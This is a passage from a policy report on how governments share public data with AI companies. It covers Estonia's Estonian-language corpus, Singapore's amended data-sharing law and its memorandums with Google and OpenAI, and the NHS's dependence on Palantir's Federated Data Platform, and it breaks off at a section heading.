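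Pakosta mentioned one possible compromise, a levy to compensate publishers, similar to the old charge on blank cassettes, according to minutes from Estonia's parliament (Riigikogu, 2025). A levy would help competition because it could pay publishers without exclusive deals. If every developer had to negotiate with every publisher, the richest companies would have the advantage, and a publisher might sell exclusive rights to the highest bidder.

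### The corpus and the law since then

Pakosta told the committee that the aim was to reach 15 billion words by the end of 2025. Six weeks before that deadline, Aedmaa and Uiboaed (2025), in *Advancing Language Resources*, reported that the institute had collected 8.03 billion, or 54% of the target. They listed these partners:

- Meta and the French company Mistral AI.
- Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, for its TildeOpen model.
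- EstLLM, a project of the University of Tartu and TalTech.
- OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open models.

OpenAI and Google were not on the list, though they could use anything the institute had published openly. Legal doubts may keep some large firms away. According to the Academy's minutes, international corporations refuse to take any risk with data that could later cause disputes. In May 2025 a justice ministry official told the parliamentary committee that the corpus excluded texts whose legal status was unclear, so that it would carry no restrictions. By October, though, Tavast expected the growing corpus to contain texts with different restrictions, so the terms will increasingly vary from text to text, even if they are the same for every developer.

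Kairit Sirts, who researches language technology at the University of Tartu, told the Academy's meeting that more text was better in principle, but that her team had seen no notable difference between models trained on larger and smaller amounts of Estonian. She suggested that the tests might be imprecise, or that the quality of the texts mattered too. If extra text really makes little difference, even exclusive access to the corpus would have given Meta little advantage.

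The law has moved slowly. In May 2025 the justice ministry was drafting a plan to apply scientific research rules to the use of personal data in AI development, according to ERR News' *Ministry mulling amendment to give AI access to public data in Estonian*. Pakosta said AI would be able to read all public texts that carry no opt-out mark. Kairi Kaldoja, an education ministry official, warned the committee that Estonia could not simply define language model training as research in its own law, because the field is so closely tied to EU law.

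A year later, Nisu and Vare (2026), in *Eesti keele digitaalne päästeoperatsioon*, still found the copyright rules unclear. Both work at the institute, and they want the purpose of the work to matter more than whether a university or a company does it. They cite a German case about LAION, a non-profit that compiled a huge dataset of links to images with descriptions. The court accepted LAION's copying as research and treated the dataset's free publication as evidence that the work wasn't commercial.

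That ruling came from a court of first instance, so it offers only modest support. But if other courts follow it, a public body that offers its texts to everyone will have a better legal defence than one that gives them to a single company. Developers would still be liable for what their models produce. In another German case, a court found that OpenAI had unlawfully copied protected works and made them available to the public.

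### Schools, Eesti.ai and defence

Not all of Estonia's other links with AI companies work this way. AI Leap, a programme started by the president and the education ministry, gives schools access to AI tools. The foundation that runs it has signed agreements with OpenAI and Google.

These tools create data that the corpus doesn't contain, namely pupils' conversations with a chatbot. Researchers want to use the conversations to study how AI affects learning, partly because political and ethical objections ruled out a trial that assigned schools at random. In October 2025 it was still unsettled who was the data controller and who was the processor. According to Eesti Teaduste Akadeemia, the school law did not adequately cover AI tools, and the data protection authority opposed storing the conversations with third parties such as Estonia's scientific computing centre. Attendees at the Academy's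 meeting were told that the conversations might disappear before anyone in Estonia had saved them.

Any developer can ask for the corpus, but only the chosen suppliers run the tools that pupils use. Conversations in which a pupil misunderstands an explanation are probably more useful for improving a school product than another billion words of news. Whether a supplier may learn from them depends on its contract, so offering the corpus to every developer doesn't prevent the chosen suppliers from having exclusive use of school data in practice.

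In January 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal launched Eesti.ai, a national programme to spread AI through the economy, together with a council of entrepreneurs and experts. Estonian Government's *Government launched the Eesti.ai initiative together with leading entrepreneurs* (2026) names education, healthcare and security as immediate priorities, and promises "smart use of data" to build applications that other countries can't. In October 2026, for one of the programme's first large contracts, the State Chancellery was looking for a company to build a €10 million platform offering AI training to at least 100,000 people, according to Daily Baltic's *State Chancellery seeks partner for 10 million euro AI training platform* (2026). Daily Baltic's *Education ministry challenges plan for new AI training portal* (2026) reported that the education ministry asked why the state couldn't expand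 its existing portals.

A training platform raises few worries about monopoly, since it doesn't give a company valuable public records. Healthcare projects might give a company such records, and the state can't publish patients' files or military data under an open licence. In June 2026 the Estonian Defence Forces and Finland's defence ministry signed a letter of intent with a single company, the defence AI developer NestAI, to share knowledge and develop technology together. According to Puolustusvoimat's *Finland and Estonia Launch Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* (2026), the letter includes no financial commitments.

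### Whether equal terms are enough

Offering the corpus to everyone prevents legal exclusivity, which EU rules would mostly have forbidden anyway, but it doesn't give every developer the means to use the data. Training a leading model from scratch costs billions, and Tavast pointed out that Meta's AI budget for 2025 was almost three times Estonia's state budget.

Smaller developers can continue training an open model, one whose maker lets others download and adapt it. Sirts's team does this with models such as Meta's Llama 3. Only 25–30% of the added text is Estonian. The rest is English and computer code, and the code helps the model keep its ability to reason. Via Baltica's *Estonia* reports that the University of Tartu, TalTech and the institute are training open models on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. Estonia's share is about 1% of LUMI's computing capacity.

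Smaller firms can also use the corpus, but they depend on a large firm having first published a good model, and Meta can stop publishing its models at any time. Critics quoted in Estonian World's *Estonia's AI gamble* feared that Estonia would come to depend on global corporations for its language's place in the digital world. Equal access to text does little to prevent that dependence.

The state also has little to bargain with. Estonian law requires public bodies, where possible, to release open data without restrictions that impede re-use, according to Riigi Teataja, the official gazette. Pakosta's slides note that the holder of data can set conditions, such as a ban on commercial use, but such a ban would exclude many of the developers Estonia most wants to attract. If, as Tavast believes, the biggest developers already have more Estonian text than the corpus contains, they could refuse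 almost any demand.

In return for its data, Estonia may get chatbots that speak better Estonian, but nobody has shown how much of any improvement comes from the corpus. Officials could at least ask developers to disclose which models they trained on it. They can check the results without a company's permission, because Estonian researchers already publish a ranking of how well models handle Estonian tasks.

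Tavast would rather see the data go into open models, because Estonia can then use the result, whereas developers of closed models keep theirs to themselves. This is a good reason to favour open developers, but requiring openness would probably backfire. Sirts told the Academy that closed commercial models were considerably better than open ones, and Estonians will use them whatever the state does. If the developers of closed models can't have the corpus, the most popular products will most likely have slightly worse Estonian.

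A condition of openness makes more sense for texts that developers can't get elsewhere. In February 2025 Pakosta said the government was discussing the archive of the public broadcaster, ERR, which taxpayers funded. If much of that archive isn't online, even a rich company would have a reason to accept terms such as free use of the resulting model by Estonian schools and universities. The state could offer the same terms to every developer.

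Equal terms work for the corpus because most of its texts were already public. Pakosta told the committee that Estonia holds other data it never wants to publish, such as court rulings with sensitive personal details. Her ministry was working on a tool that would use past rulings to estimate a person's chance of winning a case. She wanted it to run on a model that the state fully controlled, and expected to develop that model with other EU countries because of the cost. Singapore publishes datasets for the languages of its region, much as Estonia does for Estonian, and has also tried letting several companies work on data that stay under state control.

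## Sharing data under state control with several companies: Singapore

Like Estonia, Singapore cannot publish its patients' files under an open licence. Its government keeps control of such records, decides case by case which outside organisations may use them, and works with several AI companies at once. This should expose people less than publication would, and favour any one company less than the Royal Free's arrangement did. But Singapore's law leaves most decisions to ministers, and outsiders have few ways to check them.

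### The law on government data

Singapore's general privacy law, the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA), applies to private organisations but exempts public agencies from most of its duties. The privacy regulator can fine a private clinic that loses patients' records, but not a ministry that does the same. Agencies instead follow internal rulebooks and the *Public Sector (Governance) Act 2018* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2018), which took effect on 1 April 2018.

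Under the 2018 Act, a minister can direct agencies to share data with each other for any of seven purposes. These include saving money, improving services and managing the government's financial risks, according to the Commonwealth's *Public Sector Governance Act*, which reproduces the main sections. An agency acting on such a direction is not bound by the common law duty of confidence that the Royal Free breached, though it must still respect contracts and legal privilege. Officials who knowingly or recklessly disclose data beyond what the direction allows face a fine of up to S$5,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

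The Act did not cover sharing with companies or charities. An agency that wanted to give them data needed each person's consent, a specific law, or a public interest argument under the common law. *Opening Speech By MOS Jasmin Lau, For Second Reading* (Lau, 2026), which presented a bill to change this, described how the social affairs ministry wanted to help the disability agency SG Enable and several charities find people who needed support. After many rounds of legal discussion, the ministry gave them addresses but no information about anyone's disability or needs, so families had to explain their circumstances again.

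Parliament passed the bill on 12 January 2026, the day of Lau's speech. In its May 2026 update to the national AI strategy, the government scheduled the amendments to take effect in the second half of the year.

### What an agency must do before it shares a dataset

Under the amended Act, an agency that wants to give data to a company without asking the people concerned has to take roughly these steps, which Lau and MDDI's *Amendments To Public Sector (Governance) Act To Better Serve Singaporeans* (2026) describe (MDDI is the Ministry of Digital Development and Information):

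1. Show that the sharing serves one of the seven purposes, which the amendments leave unchanged.
2. Check that no other law, contract or legal privilege forbids it.
3. Remove identities if the company can do the work without them.
4. Assess whether the company can protect the data, and refuse if it can't.
5. Bind the company by contract to terms of use, including security measures, a date for deleting the data and a yearly declaration of compliance. More sensitive data require more frequent audits.
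6. Get written authorisation from the minister, or from a senior official to whom the minister has delegated the power. It must name the data, the company and the purpose.

People can't opt out. Lau (2026), in *Closing Speech By MOS Jasmin Lau, For Second Reading*, argued that gaps in the data would lead agencies to provide too few services for groups they didn't know about. This argument is reasonable for planning social care but weak for training AI. If 7% of people opted out, as in Iceland, a model's reducible error would rise by only about 2% even when *b* is 0.3, though losing their data would matter more if they differed from the people who stayed.

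### How far the rules bind an AI company

The steps do not exclude technology companies, though Lau's examples were mostly charities and community groups, and Hogan Lovells' *Singapore to expand public sector data sharing law* adds trade associations. One of the seven purposes is to make services more efficient, "whether by carrying out data analytics work or otherwise", which would probably cover a developer hired to build a fraud detector.

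Lau told Parliament that the government would never share data with partners for their commercial benefit. The difficult case for competition is a company that does useful public work and keeps a model it can sell elsewhere. Lau does not address trained models in either speech, so an agency that wants to prevent this should explicitly ban it in the terms of use.

The penalties are also weakest for anonymised data, the kind an AI developer is most likely to get. SingaporeLegalAdvice explains that the PDPA covers only data about people who can be identified. A company that misuses identifiable records can be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover, according to *Speech by Kenneth Tiong on the Public Sector (Governance) (Amendment) Bill* (Tiong, 2026), by an opposition member. The new criminal offences for misusing anonymised records apply only to individuals. Tiong objected that a company could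 design its business around the misuse and leave its employees to face prosecution.

Lau replied that the company would still be liable under its contract. But courts usually award damages for loss, and the state may lose nothing measurable when a company trains a product on state records. An agency could fix this with a contract that requires the company to make a payment or delete the model for a breach.

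Another opposition member, He (2026), asked in *Speech by He Ting Ru on the Public Sector (Governance) (Amendment) Bill* whether ministers would have to consider, before authorising a transfer, that a contractor might lawfully receive sensitive information about a competitor. Agencies hold companies' licence applications, accounts and tender bids as well as personal data. Lau did not answer the question in the closing speech.

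### TraceTogether

Tiong supported the bill but asked Parliament to remember TraceTogether. This phone app, later also offered as a wearable token, recorded which other users had been nearby so that health officials could trace people exposed to COVID-19. The government had assured the public that the data were "purely for contact tracing, period."

In January 2021 Singaporeans learned that the police could obtain the data under the Criminal Procedure Code, the general law on investigations. This required no new law, because the police already had a broad power to demand information, including any new data the government collected. The minister who had given the assurances admitted to having been "blindsided", because the assurances had not taken the existing law into account.

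After a public backlash, Parliament rushed through a law in February 2021 that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence. The legal limit was clear, but it fell short of what people had been promised because the police kept some access.

Tiong said that people felt misled and that trust is hard to rebuild. Lau denied that the episode had broken public trust, because Singaporeans kept using TraceTogether after the government explained itself. But by mid-2021 people needed the app or token to enter shopping centres and many workplaces, so continued use is poor evidence of trust. Tiong offered no measure of lost trust either.

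The episode matters for data partnerships because a statute overrode a minister's sincere promise. Lau's assurance about commercial benefit has somewhat more legal weight, since Singapore's courts may consult a minister's speech when they interpret an unclear law, but the seven purposes do not explicitly ban commercial use. A company's terms of use also cannot prevent the police from obtaining the data if a statute gives them access.

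### The dispute over oversight

The government wants the amendments mainly to make data sharing faster. Consent works badly when an agency is trying to find people it has lost touch with, and the public interest test is slow because judges have never fully defined it. Josh Lee of the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum supported this account in The Star's *Proposed law changes in Singapore will cut red tape in data sharing* (2026), saying that agencies often go through several layers of internal and legal review to decide what counts as public interest.

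He Ting Ru objected that the bill replaced rules with ministerial discretion. Lau denied this, saying that the seven purposes remain and the minister's authorisation adds a further check. Lau is right that the purposes haven't changed, but the authorisation is not an independent check if the minister wants the project to succeed. An agency that wanted to share data with a company used to need a justification that a court might reject, and now it mainly needs a minister to agree that the purpose fits.

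Tiong asked for a public register of the companies that receive data, a way for citizens to share in the benefits, and a formal review within five years. Australia's equivalent law has a register and a scheduled review. Lau said a register could be hard to maintain because agencies work with many partners, often ad hoc, and agreed only to reconsider the idea later. Lau's reason is weak because each authorisation already has to record the data, the recipient and the purpose, so an agency could compile most of a register from its existing records.

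State control doesn't guarantee security either. Malay Mail (2025) reported that in 2018 confidential data on 14,200 people in the health ministry's HIV registry leaked, and that someone used a flaw in the courts' system to open 223 case files. Outsiders can't easily tell whether agencies have improved since then, because ministers haven't so far agreed to publish enough information.

### Research data and privacy technology

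Researchers can get health data separately through a national platform called TRUST, where approved users analyse anonymised records. The platform's *Frequently Asked Questions* (enTRUST) says that it sells no data, holds no names or identity numbers, and admits only users vetted by the bodies that supply the data. PRECISE, the national precision medicine programme, requires anyone who wants its genetic data linked to health records to also get approval from TRUST's data access committee.

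Companies can apply for access, but few have been approved. *Data on Approved Access Applications to PRECISE, SG10K and HELIOS* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Health, reports 40 approved applications to use two large population studies, 34 from public-sector researchers and six from private companies. The work had led to one publication, which means little because most of the data had been available only since 2025. Tiong had also asked how many applications the platform received, how long applicants waited and how many were local start-ups. The ministry gave none of these figures, which would show whether small companies get the same chance as large ones.

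TRUST does publish a list of approved projects, which makes Lau's doubts about a register for other government data harder to accept.

The Singapore government plans to extend the platform beyond health. Its *Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2030 Plan* promises quick and safe access to de-identified government data and publicly funded datasets. If several companies can train on the same records on the platform, none gains an advantage from access alone, though officials will still have to decide whether companies may take trained models off the platform.

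Singapore is also testing *privacy-enhancing technologies*, which let organisations learn from data without seeing all of it. A government trial programme has supported nine projects in finance, healthcare and advertising. Singapore Business Review's *PDCP expands AI privacy framework amidst data-sharing barriers* (2026) reports that the privacy regulator added guidance on two of these methods in July 2026.

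One is *federated learning*. An organiser sends a copy of a model to each hospital, which trains it on its own records and returns only the changes. The organiser averages these changes, updates the model and repeats the process. The records never leave the hospitals, but the organiser ends up with a model trained on all of them. To avoid handing that model to one company, a public body could run the process itself and license it to several.

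The other is *synthetic data*, artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. They are easier to share with many developers and useful for testing software, but a model trained on them can learn only the patterns they reproduce.

### Language datasets built with Google

Singapore has taken a more open approach with language data, much like Estonia's. AI Singapore, a national research programme, worked with Google Research on Project SEALD, which builds datasets for training and testing models in Southeast Asian languages. It also built Project Aquarium with Google DeepMind, which makes such datasets available to developers across the region. AI Singapore now plans to expand Aquarium into an international library called ATLAS, starting with languages of the Global South.

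Google probably gains something from helping to choose and prepare the data, but it doesn't control the results. AI Singapore has published its SEA-LION language models and the datasets behind them. Google's competitors Alibaba and Amazon also helped to build the models. GoTo, an Indonesian company, based its own model, Sahabat-AI, on SEA-LION. A regional company can therefore benefit without paying for the data or negotiating with Google.

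### The agreements of 20 May 2026

On 20 May 2026 the digital ministry (MDDI) announced memorandums of understanding with Google and OpenAI. *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (MDDI, 2026) covers the Google memorandum, and a separate ministry press release covers the OpenAI one.

| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Expands a 2022 memorandum | First memorandum with the government on applied AI |
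| Money | No amount given | More than S$300 million from OpenAI |
| Main plans | AI tools for scientists and teachers, possible research with public hospitals, tests of AI agents | A laboratory with more than 200 staff in the next few years, training, applications for public services |
| Government data | Researchers at A*STAR, a public research agency, will analyse scientific datasets "within a governed environment" | Not mentioned |
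| Not stated | Duration, exclusivity, rights to train on data | Duration, exclusivity, rights to train on data |

A*STAR's scientists will use Google's tools on Google Cloud, and the announcement mentions protecting intellectual property. This sounds like an ordinary cloud service, in which the customer analyses its own data, and nothing suggests that Google may train on that data. But Google DeepMind is still only exploring research with hospitals on an AI "co-clinician", and that research would be hard to do without patient data at some stage.

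OpenAI's laboratory will employ *forward-deployed engineers*, who work alongside a customer's staff to build systems for them, in areas including healthcare and public services. OpenAI has already helped to build the chatbot on Chat.Gov.SG, which directs citizens to government schemes. Even if the engineers never remove any records, they will learn how agencies organise their data and where their work stalls, much as DeepMind did at the Royal Free.

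The missing terms aren't evidence of a secret data deal, because the memorandums may contain more than the ministry announced and the details may follow in separate contracts. A citizen would need to see those contracts to know what OpenAI may do with government data, which can't be inferred from the S$300 million. Other governments have signed comparable agreements with frontier developers, often with equally little published detail.

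Singapore spreads its commitments across several companies. The chip company NVIDIA announced a research laboratory at the same event, according to IMDA's *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026). Amazon's cloud business plans to invest S$23.5 billion in Singapore by 2028, and Microsoft plans to invest S$7 billion by 2029. OpenAI's commitment is about 1% of Amazon's. If OpenAI demanded exclusive access to a dataset, ministers could refuse without losing most of the country's foreign AI investment.

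### Keeping the ability to change models

GovTech, the government's technology agency, applies the same principle to its software. It built Pair, an AI assistant that more than 73,000 public officers use each month. Pair ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the American company Anthropic, when GovInsider's *An infrastructure-first approach as key to scaling public sector AI* described it. GovTech can replace the model without rebuilding the product, and the data stay in government systems.

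This works because GovTech owns the software that officers use to reach the model. The software sends each request to whichever model the agency has chosen and returns the answer. If Anthropic raised its prices, GovTech could send the requests to a competitor, and officers would keep the same screens and documents.

Switching models would still take work, because models respond differently to the same instructions and officers have created more than 31,000 custom bots on a related platform, AIBots. Someone would have to retest at least the important ones. SEA-LION, an open regional model, gives the government a partial fallback. Agencies can run it themselves, so no company can withdraw it, but it may not match the best commercial models on difficult work.

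Using several suppliers protects the government better than it protects small competitors. Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft can afford a large office in Singapore, while a start-up usually can't. The government has supported 165 start-ups through programmes it runs with big technology companies, but this makes the start-ups partly dependent on those companies. Fair access to TRUST and the open language datasets probably matters more to start-ups than the number of memorandums.

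GovTech's method is also easier to apply to a chatbot than to the databases underneath. GovTech can replace Claude fairly cheaply because the government keeps the records, the access rules and the surrounding software. A public body that buys those from a single company would find it much harder to switch.

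## Buying a data platform without becoming dependent on the supplier: Palantir and the NHS

Unlike Singapore's GovTech, NHS England rents the software behind its national data platform from Palantir, an American company that built its business on work for intelligence agencies and the military. The contract forbids Palantir from using patients' records to develop products, so it gains no data that would help it shut out rivals. Even so, ministers decided in November 2026 that the NHS would keep Palantir for two more years while it looked for a replacement.

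### From £1 to £330 million

In March 2020 NHS England needed daily figures on beds, ventilators and protective equipment from hospitals that recorded them in different ways. Palantir charged it £1 for three months' use of its data software, Foundry. Officials had no time to hold a competition, and the low price gave them little reason to hold one.

The next contract began in June. Tussell (2020), which tracks public spending, reproduces the official notice, in which NHS England described a "trial period" of up to six months and promised a full procurement for anything longer. NHS England did not award a contract through that procurement until November 2023, and in the meantime it bought from Palantir three more times without inviting rival bids.

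| Start | Price | Length | Average per year | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | £1 | 3 months | £4 | None |
| June 2020 | £1.5m | 6 months | £3m | None |
| December 2020 | about £23m | 2 years | £11.5m | None |
| December 2022 | about £11.5m | 6 months | £23m | None |
| June 2023 | about £25m | 1 year | £25m | None |
| March 2024 | up to £330m | 3 years, extendable to 7 | £47m | Open tender |

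Palantir therefore earned about £61 million from the NHS before it had to compete. The yearly cost rose partly because the company was doing more work. NHS England made the 2020 purchases through G-Cloud, an online catalogue where approved suppliers list their cloud services and prices. A public body can search it and buy the best match directly, which is lawful, quick and suited to small purchases of standard products.

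By December 2020 the purchase was no longer small or standard. The *G-Cloud 11 Call-Off Contract* that NHS England signed that month, published on Contracts Finder, covers "a unique and bespoke configuration" of Foundry. Besides tracking the virus, Palantir's software was to help allocate flu and COVID-19 vaccines, monitor the effects of leaving the EU, and show managers their staff's turnover and skills. One pandemic tool came with an option to make it a permanent monitor of hospital performance.

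The agreement also gave local NHS bodies a financial incentive to choose Palantir. With NHS England's consent, a hospital could buy its own Foundry tools on top of the national licence, and NHS England would cover the hosting fees. The agreement offered no such help to hospitals that preferred another company's software.

### How awards without competition create dependence

Each of the five early awards committed the NHS to Palantir only briefly. But during each one, engineers connected more hospital systems to Foundry and more staff learned to use it, so changing supplier would have cost more at the end of the contract than at the start. This gave officials a stronger reason each time to buy from Palantir again.

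The Cabinet Office bought its border system in a similar way. In August 2020 it signed another *G-Cloud 11 Call-Off Contract*, also on Contracts Finder, under which Palantir first tested free of charge whether it could extract data from other departments' systems. A paid year at £7.85 million followed, with two optional years at £6.125 million each. The contract could originally run until August 2023 at the latest, but the Cabinet Office extended it to March 2024 in the fifth amendment.

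The Ministry of Defence has been more candid than most buyers about the result of such a process. In December 2025 it announced a three-year agreement with Palantir, worth £240.6 million, without a competition. Ministry of Defence's *UK5* (2025), the official notice, explains that a new supplier would have to rebuild the underlying data systems, get new security approval for them and retrain staff, at significant cost and with disruption to military operations. The Procurement Act 2023 allows a public body to skip competition when changing supplier would cause "disproportionate technical difficulties".

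The rule is reasonable for each individual purchase. A tender that only one company could realistically win would waste time, and the armed forces should not lose a working system during an operation. But the rule also lets a public body become dependent on a supplier and then cite that dependence as legal grounds for not inviting other bidders. The best time to hold a competition is therefore before the first substantial contract, while switching would still cost almost nothing.

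NHS England eventually held a competition for the contract. According to its *Contract explainer*, any eligible supplier could respond, and several assessors scored the bids against set criteria. The winner was a group led by Palantir, with Accenture, PwC, Carnall Farrar and an NHS support organisation called NECS. Palantir's long experience of running the pandemic system was a legitimate strength in its bid, but the NHS had given it that advantage without a competition.

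### What the platform does and who controls each copy

The Federated Data Platform connects information that NHS organisations keep in separate systems. The House of Commons Library briefing *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026) gives the example of arranging an operation. Staff may have to look in several systems to find out what the patient needs and which operating theatres are free. The platform reads from those systems and shows the information on one screen.

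It does so roughly as follows:

1. A connection brings in data from each of the hospital's systems, such as the waiting list and the theatre timetable.
2. A program cleans the data, for example by recognising that two systems use different codes for the same operation.
3. The platform fits the result to a *data model*, a standard definition of things such as a patient, a ward or an operation and how they relate to each other.
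4. A scheduler opens a tool built on that model, sees an unused theatre slot and finds a patient who could fill it.

The platform sits above the hospital's existing systems, and the patient record system is still the main clinical record. If Foundry stopped working, doctors would still have their patients' notes, but schedulers would have to go back to checking several screens.

"Federated" means there are many copies of the platform instead of one national database. Each participating hospital trust has its own copy, and so does each integrated care board, the body that plans and pays for health services in an area. Each trust or board is the data controller for its copy and decides who may use it. NHS England runs a national copy for planning. Local bodies remove names and NHS numbers before they send data to it, using a tool NHS England bought from a different company, IQVIA. Palantir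 is a data processor for all the copies.

The Department of Health and Social Care (2026) told Parliament in August that the platform also includes AI tools, which run through a Palantir product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. An AI model can therefore work on NHS data inside the platform, even though Palantir is not allowed to train models on that data.

By the end of May 2026, 139 trusts were live on the platform, according to NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits*. A trust can be live without using the platform much. *WIN* (2026), by the legal campaign group Good Law Project, reports that 29 trusts supposedly benefiting from the system had not used it at all.

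### Why the problem is lock-in and not a data monopoly

Palantir's only right under the contract is to provide the platform to NHS users. It may not market NHS data, even in anonymised form, or use the data to develop its own products. NHS England cites training an AI model as an example of a banned use. DeepMind's 2015 agreement with the Royal Free contained no similar ban.

If Palantir obeys these terms, it has almost no way to entrench itself by learning from NHS data. The contract also doesn't stop the NHS from letting other developers analyse the same patients' records in a secure data environment. Detecting a breach is a separate problem, and the NHS made it harder by first publishing the contract with most of its pages blacked out.

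Palantir may still learn something useful from its NHS work. The December 2020 agreement let it collect data on how its software performed and how people used it, and use those data to improve its products, so long as none of them came from the NHS data themselves. It also learns how hospitals work, as DeepMind did, and can use that experience to sell software to hospitals in other countries. This is an ordinary benefit of a large customer, and a rival could gain similar experience elsewhere.

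The dependence route is still open, because the NHS may find it too hard to work without Foundry.

### What the NHS would have to rebuild

Palantir (2024) describes Foundry as combining data pipelines, a data model specific to each customer, tools for analysis and for managing work, access controls and auditing. Palantir owns Foundry, while the NHS owns some of what its staff and contractors have made with it.

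| Part of the platform | Who holds the rights | What happens if the NHS leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | NHS organisations | The originals stay in hospital systems |
| Data model | NHS England | The NHS keeps the design but must set it up again in new software |
| Tools that the NHS commissioned or built | The NHS | Code in common languages may move with some editing; screens made with Foundry's own tools need rebuilding |
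| Connections to each hospital's systems | Depends on who built them | Engineers must reconnect and test them, hospital by hospital |
| Access rules and audit logs | NHS organisations set the rules | Staff must recreate the rules and check them before any patient data move |
| Foundry | Palantir | The licence ends |

Ownership protects the NHS because, without it, Palantir could have charged the NHS for its own data model or refused to let a competitor use it. But owning a tool is of limited use if it runs only on someone else's software. If it changed supplier, the NHS would probably also have to run the old and new systems side by side for a while, because a hospital can't close its operating theatres while engineers test a new scheduler.

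NHS England lists several safeguards against lock-in, which vary in strength. NHS England can export its data at any time, and the contract sets out how to move data and services to another supplier. NHS staff develop and manage many of the national tools, which preserves knowledge of how the service works, though part of their skill is in using Foundry.

NHS England has also set up a "Solution Exchange", through which hospitals can buy tools for the platform from companies other than Palantir. This makes the NHS less dependent on Palantir for tools. But the tools generally depend on Foundry, so every popular one adds to what the NHS would have to replace if it stopped using Foundry, and makes it more dependent on Palantir as the platform's owner.

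NHS England also counts the staged commitment as a safeguard, because it promised Palantir only three years, with optional extensions of two years, one year and one year. This lets the NHS leave early but doesn't make leaving cheaper. Suppose leaving has a one-off cost of £40 million, an invented figure that includes rebuilding, retraining and running two systems. A rival with a five-year contract would have to be £8 million a year cheaper than Palantir for the NHS to break even. With a two-year contract, it would have to be £20 million a year cheaper, or about 43% below the £47 million annual average.

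Short contracts can therefore make things harder for rivals if the cost of leaving a supplier stays the same. A buyer who wants both flexibility and competition has to reduce that cost, for example by requiring tools that run on more than one company's software.

### The disputed benefits

A customer may stay with a supplier because it is satisfied or because it is stuck. To tell which, ministers need to know how much the platform helps.

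NHS England publishes counts of what staff do with a tool, such as the number of waiting-list records they review, and comparisons of a hospital's performance before and after it adopted a tool. From these comparisons, NHS England and Palantir have credited the platform's scheduling tool, Inpatients, with roughly 100,000 extra operations. They have also credited OPTICA, which tracks patients who are ready to go home, with a fall of about 15% in the days that patients spend in hospital after they are fit to leave. The Department of Health and Social Care told Parliament in April 2026 that the platform's own team chose the measures for each product while developing it.

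A before-and-after comparison can overstate a tool's effect because it includes growth that would have happened anyway. Suppose a hospital did 1,000 operations a month before it adopted the scheduler and 1,050 afterwards. NHS England's method would attribute all 50 extra operations to the tool. If operations at similar hospitals without the tool also rose by 5%, the tool added nothing; if they rose by 2%, it added about 30 a month; and if they rose by 8%, the hospital did worse than its peers. Hospitals across England were trying to clear the pandemic backlog in these years, so some growth was likely with or without Palantir.

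On 6 June 2026 NHS England added a sentence to its methods page saying that it could not "draw conclusions about cause and effect", because it had not controlled for other factors. Members of the public and journalists complained to the Office for Statistics Regulation, the official watchdog for government figures. In its July findings, *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)*, the regulator welcomed the caveat but understood why many people saw it as a significant change. NHS England told the regulator that it had never claimed to show causes.

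NHS England promised to put the caveat on the main benefits page, publish figures for individual trusts, and make clear that hospitals wrote the success stories on its website and that it had not verified them. The regulator also expected it to make sure ministers used the figures accurately. According to Good Law Project, the health minister James Frith repeated one of the disputed figures in Parliament in November, after the regulator had branded it misleading. The regulator did not use that word in its statement, but said NHS England and ministers needed to be clearer about what the figures could show.

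Critics have produced weak figures too. Foxglove, another legal campaign group, found that a third of trusts using the platform's tools were doing fewer operations than before they adopted them. This is also a before-and-after comparison, and strikes or building work might have caused the drop. The finding undermines the claim that the tools reliably raise output, but it doesn't show that they do harm.

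The Health Foundation (2026), a charity that funds health research, analysed OPTICA independently, using public data on discharge delays and the names of trusts that had the tool. NHS England has agreed to invite the foundation's analysts to contribute to a full evaluation by Imperial College London, which will start with Inpatients and OPTICA.

Trusts adopted the platform at different times, which complicates evaluation but could also help it. Beraja and colleagues compared Chinese firms that won their contracts at different times, and a similar design could compare early trusts with ones that joined later. The main threat to such a study is that keen or well-run hospitals may have joined first.

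Imperial's final evaluation report is due in 2029, according to *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026), which is too late for the most important decisions. By then the NHS should have chosen a new supplier, and may have spent a lot of money replacing a tool without knowing whether it worked. Interim results on the two main tools would help if Imperial published them before the NHS wrote the requirements for the new contract.

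Palantir's defenders can point out that the government's major-projects authority rated the programme "Green" in July 2025, a rating it gave to only 14% of major programmes. The rating means the programme was on track to deliver what it had planned, but it doesn't measure whether patients got operations sooner.

### Two committees and the government's reply

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examined the government's plans for digital services in *Rewiring the state* (June 2026). The cross-party committee found that public bodies depended on a few large technology companies, such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon, and that the government seemed "worryingly comfortable with this". In the announcement *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026), it called Palantir the most concerning example and its growing role an "unacceptable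 point of weakness".

The committee argued that Palantir was not the only company able to connect public databases and that nobody should treat lock-in as inevitable. It wanted ministers to end the NHS contract at the first opportunity, in March 2027, and either build a replacement in-house or find a British supplier. The Health and Social Care Committee made a similar request in July and wanted an alternative in time for the following spring, according to Morning Star's *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir*.

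NHS England and Palantir reject the charge of lock-in. As Powell summarises their position, the NHS awarded the contract through a competition, the contract contains safeguards, and the platform is improving services. They are right about the 2023 competition, but that doesn't address the committee's concern, because a supplier can win fairly and still become very hard to replace.

The committee's remedies also have limits. A British supplier would reduce the risk of a foreign government interfering with the service, but it wouldn't reduce lock-in if it also owned the only software on which the NHS's tools could run. An in-house replacement would avoid that problem, but NHS England would have to recruit and keep enough engineers to run it.

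In its October reply, the government agreed to develop a strategy against lock-in, based on open standards and more expertise inside government, but it did not commit either way on the Palantir contract, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

### Why leaving in 2027 was hard

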